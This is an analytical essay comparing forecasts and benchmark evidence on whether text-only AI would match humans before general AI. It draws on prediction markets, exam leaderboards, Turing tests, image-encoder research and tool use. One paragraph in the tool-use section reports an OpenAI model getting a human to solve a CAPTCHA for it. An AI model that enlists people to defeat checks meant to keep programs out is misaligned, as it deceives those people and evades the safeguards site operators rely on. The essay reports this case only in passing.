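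Forecasts of the result vary with the exact question. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, put the chance that a machine would pass at 85% in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). Two months earlier, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, had put Kurzweil's chances at 60% in the market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* That market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that he has won, so even if a machine is good enough to pass, he can't win unless someone organises the test in time.

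Forecasts of similar tests on the same site also differ. In September 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median date of April 2029, with a 75% chance by December 2033. That puts the chance before 2030 between 50% and 75%, well below the 85% for Kurzweil's test.

### Two kinds of general AI on Metaculus

The best-known forecasts of AGI come from two other Metaculus questions. One now asks about the first "weakly general" AI, but an older version of its page is titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Headlines about this question could therefore use either "AGI" or "weakly general AI" for the same four criteria.

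The first two criteria involve only text. The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for a machine that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. It must also score at least 90% on pronoun puzzles like the one about the lorry and the bridge. The other two criteria require visual input. The system must beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

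A single system has to do all of this and be able, for instance, to identify objects while it plays the game. A text-only system therefore could not meet the question's criteria, even if it wrote better than any human. The criteria do not allow an evaluator to type out the SAT problems and describe the diagrams in words.

In August 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. By 26 July 2026, it was 23 August 2028, according to the site's list of questions on AGI. The forecast date moved 16 months later in 11 months, while AI systems were improving quickly. One possible explanation is that forecasters doubt anyone will bother to demonstrate all four abilities in one system. The Loebner competition last took place in 2019, and few laboratories have a commercial reason to demonstrate skill at an Atari game from 1984.

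The question about the first "general AI system" has harder criteria. It requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can also exchange images and audio files. The system must score well on written questions from many fields and on programming problems like those in job interviews. It must also assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when given suitable robotic equipment. The written questions and programming problems are text, the Turing test is partly text, and assembling the car requires vision and physical manipulation.

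In July 2026, forecasters' median date for this question was October 2032, a month later than the date the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, had recorded in March. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, uses the same criteria and has shown an expected date in 2036. Part of the difference arises because an expected date is a mean. A small chance of waiting until the end of the century pushes a mean back by years, while a median does not depend on how late the latest dates are.

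### Every job and every task

Surveys of experts tend to define AGI by the work that people do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A text-only system could not meet this standard, because these occupations include radiology, film editing and interpreting, which involve images, video and speech. The requirement to excel in every such occupation also makes the standard far stricter than the one in *Levels of AGI*, and even an excellent multimodal system would fall short if it were only an average film editor.

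The median expert on the institute's panel expects this in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate is an 80% chance that most of its members will agree by 2100 that AGI exists, so without that assumption, the year by which the chance reaches 50% would be later than 2050.

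*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project, which included physical work in its questions. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. Other respondents were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116.

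### What the dates can and cannot be used for

| Definition or question | Kinds of task | Can a text-only system meet it? | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal parity | Written | Yes | None |
| AGI score of 100 | Written, visual and auditory | No, 72 points at most | None |
| Levels of AGI | Most non-physical tasks | Depends on the list of tasks | None |
| Kurzweil-Kapor bet | Typed conversation | Yes | 85% before 2030 (September 2025), or 60% that Kurzweil wins (July 2025) |
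| Weakly general AI | Written and visual | No | August 2028 |
| First general AI | Written, visual, auditory and robotic | No | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | All mainly non-physical jobs | No | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| High-level machine intelligence | All tasks | No | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | All occupations | No | 2116 |

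The dates in the table don't consistently run from text to pictures to robots. The bet is due by the end of 2029, and the question with the model car has a date in 2032, which fits that order. But the Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical jobs and has a median of 2050, while AI Impacts includes all physical work and has a median of 2047. Adding physical work to a definition can't make AGI arrive earlier, so the differences between these dates can't be due only to what each definition includes.

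The two dates from AI Impacts show how much a question's wording alone can change a forecast. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to take over every occupation too. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart in the same survey. Given an effect that large, the four-year difference between the two Metaculus questions is little evidence about the effect of the model car, and even less about text.

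Even perfectly consistent forecasters would not produce gaps that measured the text limit. A question with several criteria resolves only when a system meets the slowest of them. If $T_{\text{text}}$ is the date when a system meets the written criteria and $T_{\text{other}}$ is the date when it meets the rest, the question resolves at

$$T = \max(T_{\text{text}},\, T_{\text{other}}),$$

and the text limit saves $T - T_{\text{text}}$. If written tasks take until 2032 and the model car is ready in 2029, the limit saves nothing. If it is the other way round, the limit saves three years. A forecast of $T$ alone does not distinguish the two cases, and subtracting the date of a different question doesn't help, because that question has different written criteria. Both Metaculus questions also need sight, so neither of them gives a date for text alone.

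Another forecast comes closer to estimating the gap between text-only intelligence and AGI. In October 2025, the Metaculus page for the long Turing test listed a related question about how many years will pass between the silver Turing test and AGI. The median answer was 1.33 years, with half of the forecasts between 1.07 and 2.84. If passing a typed Turing test amounted to mastering text, the text-only target would be only a little nearer than AGI. But the question had just 41 forecasters, and a machine can pass such a test without being able to do a lawyer's written work. The interval also depends on when someone holds the test. If a machine is ready to pass in 2027 but nobody tests it until 2030, the measured gap will be three years too short.

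## Whether text tasks are mastered sooner than others

Test results are more direct evidence than forecasts of whether text is the easier part of AGI. If it is, AI systems should do better on written tests than on tests with pictures, screens or physical objects, and the tasks they still fail should mostly require sight or movement. AI systems tend to be more reliable with text than with pictures when the tasks are short, but some of their most serious remaining failures are in written work.

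### Written exams

Language models now score over 90% on older exams such as MMLU, so researchers needed harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,500 of them from experts in dozens of subjects. Each has a definite, checkable answer that is hard to find with a quick search. One question is about how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. Of the 2,500 questions, 2,158 have no images.

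On 1 April 2025, the best score in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) was 18.57%. The testing company Artificial Analysis also leaves out the image questions, so that it can compare all models on the same material. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5%. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* with 61.4%, presumably on the same text questions. The best score more than tripled in about 18 months, but the comparison is not exact, because Scale AI's margins of error imply that it used about 2,360 questions, while Artificial Analysis used 2,158.

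Nobody knows what a perfect system would score on Humanity's Last Exam, because some of the official answers are probably wrong. In July 2025, FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's team partly replicated this finding, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes a revised set called HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, 272 of them with an image.

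A good score on such an exam is also far from mastery of written work. A contract or a letter to a worried patient has no single right answer to grade against. The exam's creators write that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence", as quoted in a University of Sydney article (2026).

### Typed conversation

The 73% figure for GPT-4.5 comes from the best-known modern Turing test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Each interrogator typed to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. The test had 284 participants, who each took part in eight rounds, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts to test whether language models can tell people from programs.

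GPT-4.5 did this well only when the experimenters told it to adopt a humanlike persona. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports that without that instruction, interrogators chose it as the human 36% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B 38% of the time. Bergen thinks the models can appear human but are worse at working out what that would take. The interrogators also chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so five minutes is evidently too short for people to identify even a primitive program reliably.

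Jones and Bergen then ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants, using GPT-5 and the same Llama model. The models passed as human again, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. However, each judge in Kurzweil's bet spends eight times as long with the machine.

Other researchers have changed the language or the number of people in the conversation. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. Only 36 people completed it, and each acted as judge and respondent at once.

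*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group chats among several people and several programs. When participants labelled someone as human, they were right half the time, and they recognised about 66% of the real humans. The programs did this well even though their messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, which might have given them away. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read two group discussions, one real and one written by a model, and picked the real one 61% of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge, and with 16 posts readers did little better than chance. But readers could not ask questions, which makes this test easier for the model than an interview.

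These results show that models have become good at casual typed conversation, which Landgrebe and Smith thought impossible. Like Kurzweil's bet, they reveal little about longer written work.

### Screens, pictures and robots

Tasks on a computer screen are a useful comparison because they include much office work and usually require an agent to see the screen. OSWorld, a test from 2024, has 369 such tasks in ordinary programs. Several developers now report scores above the human level on a checked version of it, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). AI systems can therefore do short office tasks even when those tasks require sight.

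The successor, OSWorld 2.0, is much harder. Its 108 workflows take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that an agent needs more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and that most tasks involve at least two programs or services.

Scores on this test come in two forms that are easy to confuse. If $s_i$ is the agent's score on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and there are $N$ tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them as

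$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$ is 1 if the agent completed the whole task and 0 otherwise. An agent that does nine tenths of every workflow has a partial score of 90 and a binary score of 0. An employer who has to find and finish the last tenth may care more about the binary score.

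*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* lists the failures that the test's designers examined: losing track of constraints, mishandling intermediate information, overlooking what the screen does not show, and failing to verify results. An agent could make all of these mistakes in a text adventure. Sight causes other errors, such as identifying the right button and clicking slightly beside it, but it has little to do with why these long tasks are difficult.

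The best evidence that text is easier comes from giving the same models simple tasks with and without pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count the steamless coffee mugs at the front of a picture. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

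The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, grouped the prompts into families of four similar versions and ran them repeatedly. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but on average they got whole families consistently right only 85.8% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

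The 73% figure depends partly on how the researchers chose the prompts. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it and the failure would seem absurd to people. Including more or fewer pictures would also have changed the figure. The result about reasoning time is more informative because it suggests that a method that works well for written problems is less useful for perception. This supports Emmert-Streib's choice of text, though the gap may be closing. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

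Physical work is harder to compare. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Production lines are controlled and repetitive. Wozniak's coffee test is much harder because the kitchen is unfamiliar, so success at sorting parts is weak evidence that a robot could do housework. The result does show that a robot can do one useful physical job before any system has mastered every kind of written work.

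### Models without image input

Most leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5, accept pictures as well as text. Their scores on written questions show that text tasks are within reach of a multimodal system, but a system trained only on text might do worse. For example, a multimodal model may learn the shapes of molecules from diagrams and then use that knowledge to answer a written chemistry question.

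A fairer comparison is between multimodal and text-only models from the same period on the same written questions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and V3.2 without image input, and GLM-5.0, from another Chinese company, also appears to take only text. Scale AI's April 2025 results include R1. V3.2 and GLM-5.0 appear in two March 2026 lists from Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results: *General Knowledge and Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) text-only* and *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only*. Models in the second list could use tools, which raises scores a great deal.

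| Text questions from Humanity's Last Exam | Model without image input | Its score | Best score on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.57% | 18.57% |
| March 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1% | 36.6% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| March 2026, with tools | GLM-5.0 | 50.4% | 54.2% (Seed-2.0-Pro) |

The best score is higher in every row, but many multimodal models did no better than the text-only ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost level with GPT-5, at 25.3%, and ten points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.0 was less than three points behind Claude Opus 4.6 and ahead of Gemini 3.0 Pro. As early as April 2025, DeepSeek-R1 beat Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Qwen2-VL-72B, which can both read images. These results suggest that pictures aren't essential for answering expert questions in writing.

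Llama-3.1-405B gives similar evidence about conversation. Meta released it without image input, yet it was one of the two models that did well in Jones and Bergen's test when they gave it the persona.

The models in this comparison differ in size, cost and developer as well as in their inputs, so a four-point gap could have many causes. A text-only model may also have trained on text written by a multimodal model, and so may have picked up facts that first had to be learned from pictures. All three rows also use the same exam, which mostly tests academic knowledge. The experiments on physical knowledge suggest that a text-only model would have more trouble with questions about kneading dough than with questions about hummingbird tendons.

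None of this shows whether training on images makes a model better at text. Images could help by supplying facts that people seldom write down, or hurt by using up computing power and capacity in the model. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without, and give both the same written tasks.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDP.pdf, a test that covers long professional documents. Every model receives the full extracted text, and models that accept images usually receive pictures of the pages as well. Running the same multimodal model with and without the pictures would measure how much they help during the test, but not how much the model had already gained from pictures in training.

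### Written work that still fails

Machine learning research is nearly all text. Researchers read papers, write code, look at numbers and write up the results. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' original authors could judge the results with unusual expertise.

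One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was designed to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

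The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. The agent working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped after five hours because the first looked promising. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data, found that they failed, and concluded that no method of that kind would work. A separate reviewing program repeatedly rejected the drafts and pointed out many of the faults human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their credit for the model unspent.

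The persona paper also had no figures in its main text, while the original paper had 15. An agent better with pictures might have included some, but figures would not have fixed the choice of data or the unsupported conclusions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all of the same failures, so the first agent's software probably did not cause them. Newer models have come out since and may do better.

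AI systems have done much better on research problems when a program can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that beat human experts at making a small language model train faster, where the score is a single number. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted progress, with formal verification, on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. These tasks and the rejected papers are all mostly text, but they differ in how easily the agent can tell whether it is succeeding.

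This distinction matters for the text-only target because much written work can't be checked automatically. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one user's impression, but a model that misreads its instructions will write a poor contract even if it knows the law well.

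Evidence about lasting memory is thinner, partly because tests tend to avoid it. AA-Briefcase, another test from Artificial Analysis, simulates business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, but the model starts each task afresh, with standard reference files in place of its own earlier work. This makes scores easier to compare, because an early mistake can't ruin later tasks. However, a high score would not show that a model could handle the lawyer's six-month case. GPT-5's zero for long-term storage is still a reason for doubt, although that model dates from 2025.

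### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI progress is not a ladder with narrow programs at the bottom, human-level AGI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. People who imagine such a ladder naturally assume that a narrower target must be reached earlier. Like Legg and Hutter, Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence by success at goals in many environments, but they think there is no principled way to list all the possible goals and environments and weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally reasonable formula might give a very different result.

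Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not deny that some systems can do more than others, but they see no sharp division between narrow and general intelligence, because people are limited too. People cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they tend not to count these limits as failures of intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman ability with errors few people would make, sometimes within a single subject. One example is an image classifier that mislabels a picture after a change too small for a person to see. Critics often take this as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people therefore lack general intelligence.

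By the same reasoning, a model that miscounts coffee mugs may still be excellent at law, and one that answers most of Humanity's Last Exam may be unable to tell when its own research has failed. The results above fit this description well, since the gap in performance between written questions with definite answers and written projects without them is at least as large as the gap between text and pictures.

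This weakens, but does not overturn, the argument that the text-only target will be reached earlier because it is narrower. If AGI includes every written task at the same standard, the text-only target can't come later than AGI, but it might come only slightly earlier. The 72-point maximum for a text-only system does not settle the question, because it depends on weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call arbitrary.

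Their view also creates a problem for any target that requires success at every task, including AGI definitions with that requirement. If AI systems keep having odd gaps, a system could be far better than people at almost all written work and still not meet Emmert-Streib's definition because it keeps getting some simple written task wrong. About a quarter of the errors in Humanity's First Exam were outside visual perception, so such gaps also occur in other kinds of task. Limiting the tasks to text makes the problem smaller but does not remove it.

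Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest if different abilities are only weakly correlated. They acknowledge that a single scale loses less information when abilities are closely correlated, as they may be among AI models that improve for the same reasons, such as more computing power and better training. A developer could then reasonably expect better reasoning to help with both contracts and photographs. A single scale would be more useful in that case, but much of the work needed for the text-only target would also lead to AGI.

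## Whether a text-only limit lasts

A system built to be text-only may not stay that way. Emmert-Streib regarded ChatGPT's text world as a property of its environment rather than a technical limitation, and he thought genuine AGI would need "substantial extensions" to go beyond it. The objection is that these extensions are fairly easy. Someone can represent pictures and sound as text, attach an image encoder to the finished model, or let the model operate other programs by writing code. Customers also give developers a reason to try these methods.

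### What happened to ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it took in text and produced text. In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which let the program search the web, run code and use other companies' services. Image input and spoken conversation followed in September 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that looks at pictures of a web page and clicks, scrolls and types. By July 2025, ChatGPT itself could use a computer in this way.

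The journal accepted Emmert-Streib's paper in April 2024. By then ChatGPT had been able to take images as input for about half a year, so it no longer had the text-only limit that he had decided to leave in place.

On one reading he was still right, since a text adventure contains only text no matter who plays it. OpenAI moved ChatGPT out of the text world without changing that world. But this means the limit lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. ChatGPT is also a single product from a company that was aiming for AGI all along, so its history shows that such a limit can disappear quickly but not that it always will.

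### Pictures and sound written as text

The formal argument about translators left open whether a real language model could do anything useful with a picture spelled out as digits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested this by using language models to compress images and speech.

Their method relies on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives probability $p$ to the symbol that actually comes next, a technique called arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/256 costs eight. The whole sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$ then takes about

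$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

bits. Training a language model already minimises this quantity for text, so the experimenters only had to give the finished model something other than text.

They used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which had learned from websites, books and computer code. They cut small greyscale patches, 32 by 64 pixels, out of photographs and passed them to the model with one byte for each pixel. Chinchilla compressed the patches to 48.0% of their original size, while PNG, a format designed for images, managed 58.5%. It compressed recorded speech to 21.0%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives even better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

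At 48%, a pixel takes 3.84 bits on average instead of 8, so the model typically gave the correct shade a probability of about 1 in 14, compared with 1 in 256 for a blind guess among 256 shades. The model had almost certainly not been trained on pictures in this form. It inferred the pattern in each patch from the pixels it had already processed, much as a chatbot picks up a new task from its instructions.

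When Delétang and colleagues trained three small models on Wikipedia text alone, the models' "compressed" images came out about twice as large as the originals. Chinchilla did compress images, but that is well short of seeing them, since predicting the next shade of grey is much easier than recognising what a picture shows. When given the left half of every row in a photograph, Chinchilla produced a right half that looked plausible near the join and then deteriorated.

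The advantage also shrinks with better recordings. The earlier tests used 8-bit speech, which allows only 256 levels for each sample of the sound wave, while 16-bit CD audio allows 65,536. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) turned the bytes of music, speech and birdsong into gibberish text and gave it to Llama-2-7B, a text model from Meta. Llama compressed the audio less than FLAC did on 11 of the 12 datasets. It reduced the size of 24-bit commercial music files by only about 7%, while FLAC reduced it by 39%. The same Llama model had beaten FLAC in the 2023 tests, so the model's size doesn't explain the result.

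Long and colleagues also trained their own models directly on audio. One with 90 million parameters compressed recordings of Beethoven's piano sonatas to about an eighth of their size. Llama, which is nearly 80 times larger, reduced them only to three quarters. A text model can therefore compress raw audio, but a far smaller model trained on audio does it much better.

A description in words is a more practical encoding than a list of bytes. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write conversations about photographs. In place of each photograph, they gave it several captions and a list of objects with coordinates. For a picture of an underground car park, the captions mentioned people trying to fit their luggage into a large car, and the list gave the position of each person, backpack and suitcase. GPT-4 then wrote questions and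 answers as if it were looking at the scene, including an exchange about the difficulty of getting everything into the car.

GPT-4 produced 158,000 examples of this kind, with ChatGPT helping in early trials. But GPT-4 depended on captions and coordinates that others had supplied, and it could not check whether there was a second car behind the first.

### What text training contributes to sight

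Training on text may also prepare a model to handle pictures it receives later. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) report more than 100 controlled experiments on this in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. In the main comparisons, they then gave every model the same image encoder and the same further training with pictures, so any differences in visual ability had to come from the text. Most of the models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens of text.

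The most useful text was code, mathematics and scientific reasoning. Increasing its share of the mixture improved the models' scores on visual tests until it reached about 75%. Descriptions of colours, shapes and positions also helped at first, but adding more soon made little difference. The best blend in one search had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description.

That blend scored an average of 32.7% across 16 visual tests, and the worst blend in the same search scored 30.7%, so the choice of blend mattered little. Tests with three different encoders gave more persuasive evidence. With each one, a larger share of reasoning text improved performance on visual tasks that required reasoning, and the pattern was similar. This suggests that the models had learned something from text that they could apply to pictures from any source.

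Perception tasks, such as reading the words in a photograph, depended more on the encoder and on training with pictures. When Han and colleagues removed the perception examples from that training, scores on those tasks dropped most. A text-trained model thus has part of what it needs for sight, but it has to learn the rest from images.

It is hard to keep visual ability out of a system by training it only on text. The text that helps most with pictures is the kind a text-only system needs for proofs and programming, so a developer can't leave it out. Language models can even produce pictures by writing code that draws them. Han and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which ordinary vision programs trained on such drawings could handle real photographs.

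### Attaching an image encoder

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into lists of numbers describing its parts. A language model can't use these lists directly, because it expects token embeddings. Liu and colleagues connected the two with a single matrix. If $X_v$ is the picture and $g$ is the encoder, then

$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W Z_v .$$

The matrix $W$ converts each list in $Z_v$ into one the length of a word embedding. The model receives the results, $H_v$, together with the embeddings of the user's question, and answers as usual. The lists in $H_v$ only have to be in a form that the model can learn to use, so they need not match any actual words.

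The connection is small. If the encoder produces lists of 1,024 numbers and the model's embeddings have 4,096, $W$ contains about 4.2 million numbers, less than a thousandth as many as a model with 7 billion parameters. The connection also makes pictures much shorter than the digit-by-digit encoding does. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, every picture took up the space of 576 tokens, while the colour photograph considered earlier needed more than a million.

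Liu and colleagues built LLaVA from a pretrained encoder and Vicuna, a pretrained text-only model, and trained it in two stages. In the first, they adjusted only $W$, using 595,000 captioned pictures, until the model could produce the caption when it received $H_v$. In the second, they also adjusted the language model, using the 158,000 examples from GPT-4. Training ran on eight A100 processors. The resulting system could hold a conversation about a photograph, which it had learned to do mostly from examples GPT-4 wrote while working from text.

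According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), most of LLaVA's ability with images comes from this tuning rather than a complicated design. The main requirement is therefore a good set of examples, and Liu and colleagues published theirs along with the code.

For *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), volunteers and researchers attached an image encoder to Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, within a computing budget of $16,000. The largest training stage used 85 million captioned images and took 3.7 days on 128 A800 processors. The 8-billion-parameter version did better than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of 27 visual tests. It scored 95.0% on questions about scanned documents, but only 62.2% on a counting test and 25.6% on mathematics problems with pictures.

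The contributors call this building a model "from scratch", but Qwen3 and the encoder already existed, and the $16,000 doesn't include the cost of training them. The $16,000 is still the relevant figure for whether a text-only limit lasts, because the text-only system would already exist too. A small company or a university department could easily afford that.

Several families of openly released models have gone through this change. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) identifies the language models that some of them are built on.

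| Language model | Version that reads images | Who added the images |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | LLaVA, 2023 | Researchers at two American universities and Microsoft |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 Vision, 2024 | Meta, which also made the language model |
| Qwen2.5 | InternVL3, April 2025 | OpenGVLab |
| Qwen3 | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 2025 | Open-source contributors |

In three of the four cases, the people who added images had not made the language model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training), others can add images even if the developer chose to stay with text. The resulting systems are not necessarily weak. *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes the successor to InternVL3 that comes in sizes up to 241 billion parameters, and claims slightly better results than GPT-5 on general tasks with images, based on the developers' own comparison.

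### Operating other programs through code

A text-only model can also leave a task to another program. *Building AGI One Word at a Time* (Smart and Clowes, 2026) explains how this works, using the example of counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong.

The question is hard for a model because it receives tokens, not separate letters. The model writes a three-line program. The first line stores the word, the second counts the r's, and the third prints the result. Software connected to the model runs the program in an interpreter and adds the output, "3", to the text in the model's context. The model then uses that result to answer the user.

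The model has got past a weakness in how it reads text while producing only text. Smart and Clowes apply the same idea to images. A model that can't interpret a picture can send it to a separate vision program, read the written result, and use it to choose its next query. For example, if the first result describes five mugs on a table, the next query might be which of them are steaming.

Some argue that a model with enough knowledge of programming can in principle do anything an ordinary computer can. This is true if the model also has an interpreter and enough memory and time. It could likewise operate a laboratory instrument or a robot that accepts written commands and returns written results.

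Counting letters is about the easiest case, though, because the answer is exact and immediate, and a mistake in the program does no damage. A robot may drop a glass before the model reads the next report. The report also contains only what the robot's sensors and software can describe in words, and the robot programs described earlier often failed to follow instructions even with a camera. Calling a vision program has a similar weakness to using a caption, since the model won't learn that one of the mugs is cracked unless it asks or the program mentions it.

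The outside help can also be a person. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of advanced AI, mentions an OpenAI model that came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it, a puzzle, often with distorted letters or pictures, that websites use to keep programs out.

Whether such a system is still text-only depends on where its boundary is drawn. Smart and Clowes draw it widely, comparing a model that uses tools to a person who thinks with notebooks and diagrams. They suggest that general intelligence might consist largely of skill at drawing on outside resources. On that view, the model and the vision program together can interpret a picture, but on a narrower view the language model still cannot see it. The distinction matters little to customers, who only want the picture interpreted.

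### Why customers want more

The technical routes matter only if someone has a reason to take them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the best-known argument that someone will. The argument is about limiting what an AI can do, not about limiting it to text. A tool AI gives a person information and leaves the decision to them, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI carries the decision out. Some people had proposed building only tools to get the benefits of AI without the risks.

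Gwern argues on economic grounds that the better a program gets, the more its owner loses by keeping a person in the process, because the person becomes the slowest part. Suppose a program takes an hour to analyse a problem and a person takes another hour to check the result and act on it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a better program needs only one minute, the process takes 61 minutes with the person and one minute without, so removing the person makes it 61 times as fast.

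People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which humans play with the help of chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose between moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

The other half of the argument, about intelligence, is that a system can learn more from the same amount of data if it can choose what to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think. A clinical trial that adjusts to its early results, for instance, can often stop sooner than one with a fixed plan. Gwern adds that an agent can always do what a tool does by choosing not to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn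 when acting doesn't help.

*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the plans a tool would recommend. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best way to achieve a goal. If the tool is one of the most effective resources they have, the best plan may be to use it as an agent, even if the tool has no wishes of its own.

The economic argument applies fairly well to the text limit. If an insurance company has to pay someone to describe photographs of damaged cars to a text-only system, that person slows the process, and a system that reads the photographs itself will be cheaper. The comparison with the best tool applies less well. A model that accepts pictures can ignore them, but learning to interpret them uses data and computing power that might otherwise have gone into text, so it might be somewhat worse at text than a model of the same size trained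 only on text. The exam results of DeepSeek-V3.2, which takes no images, do not rule this out.

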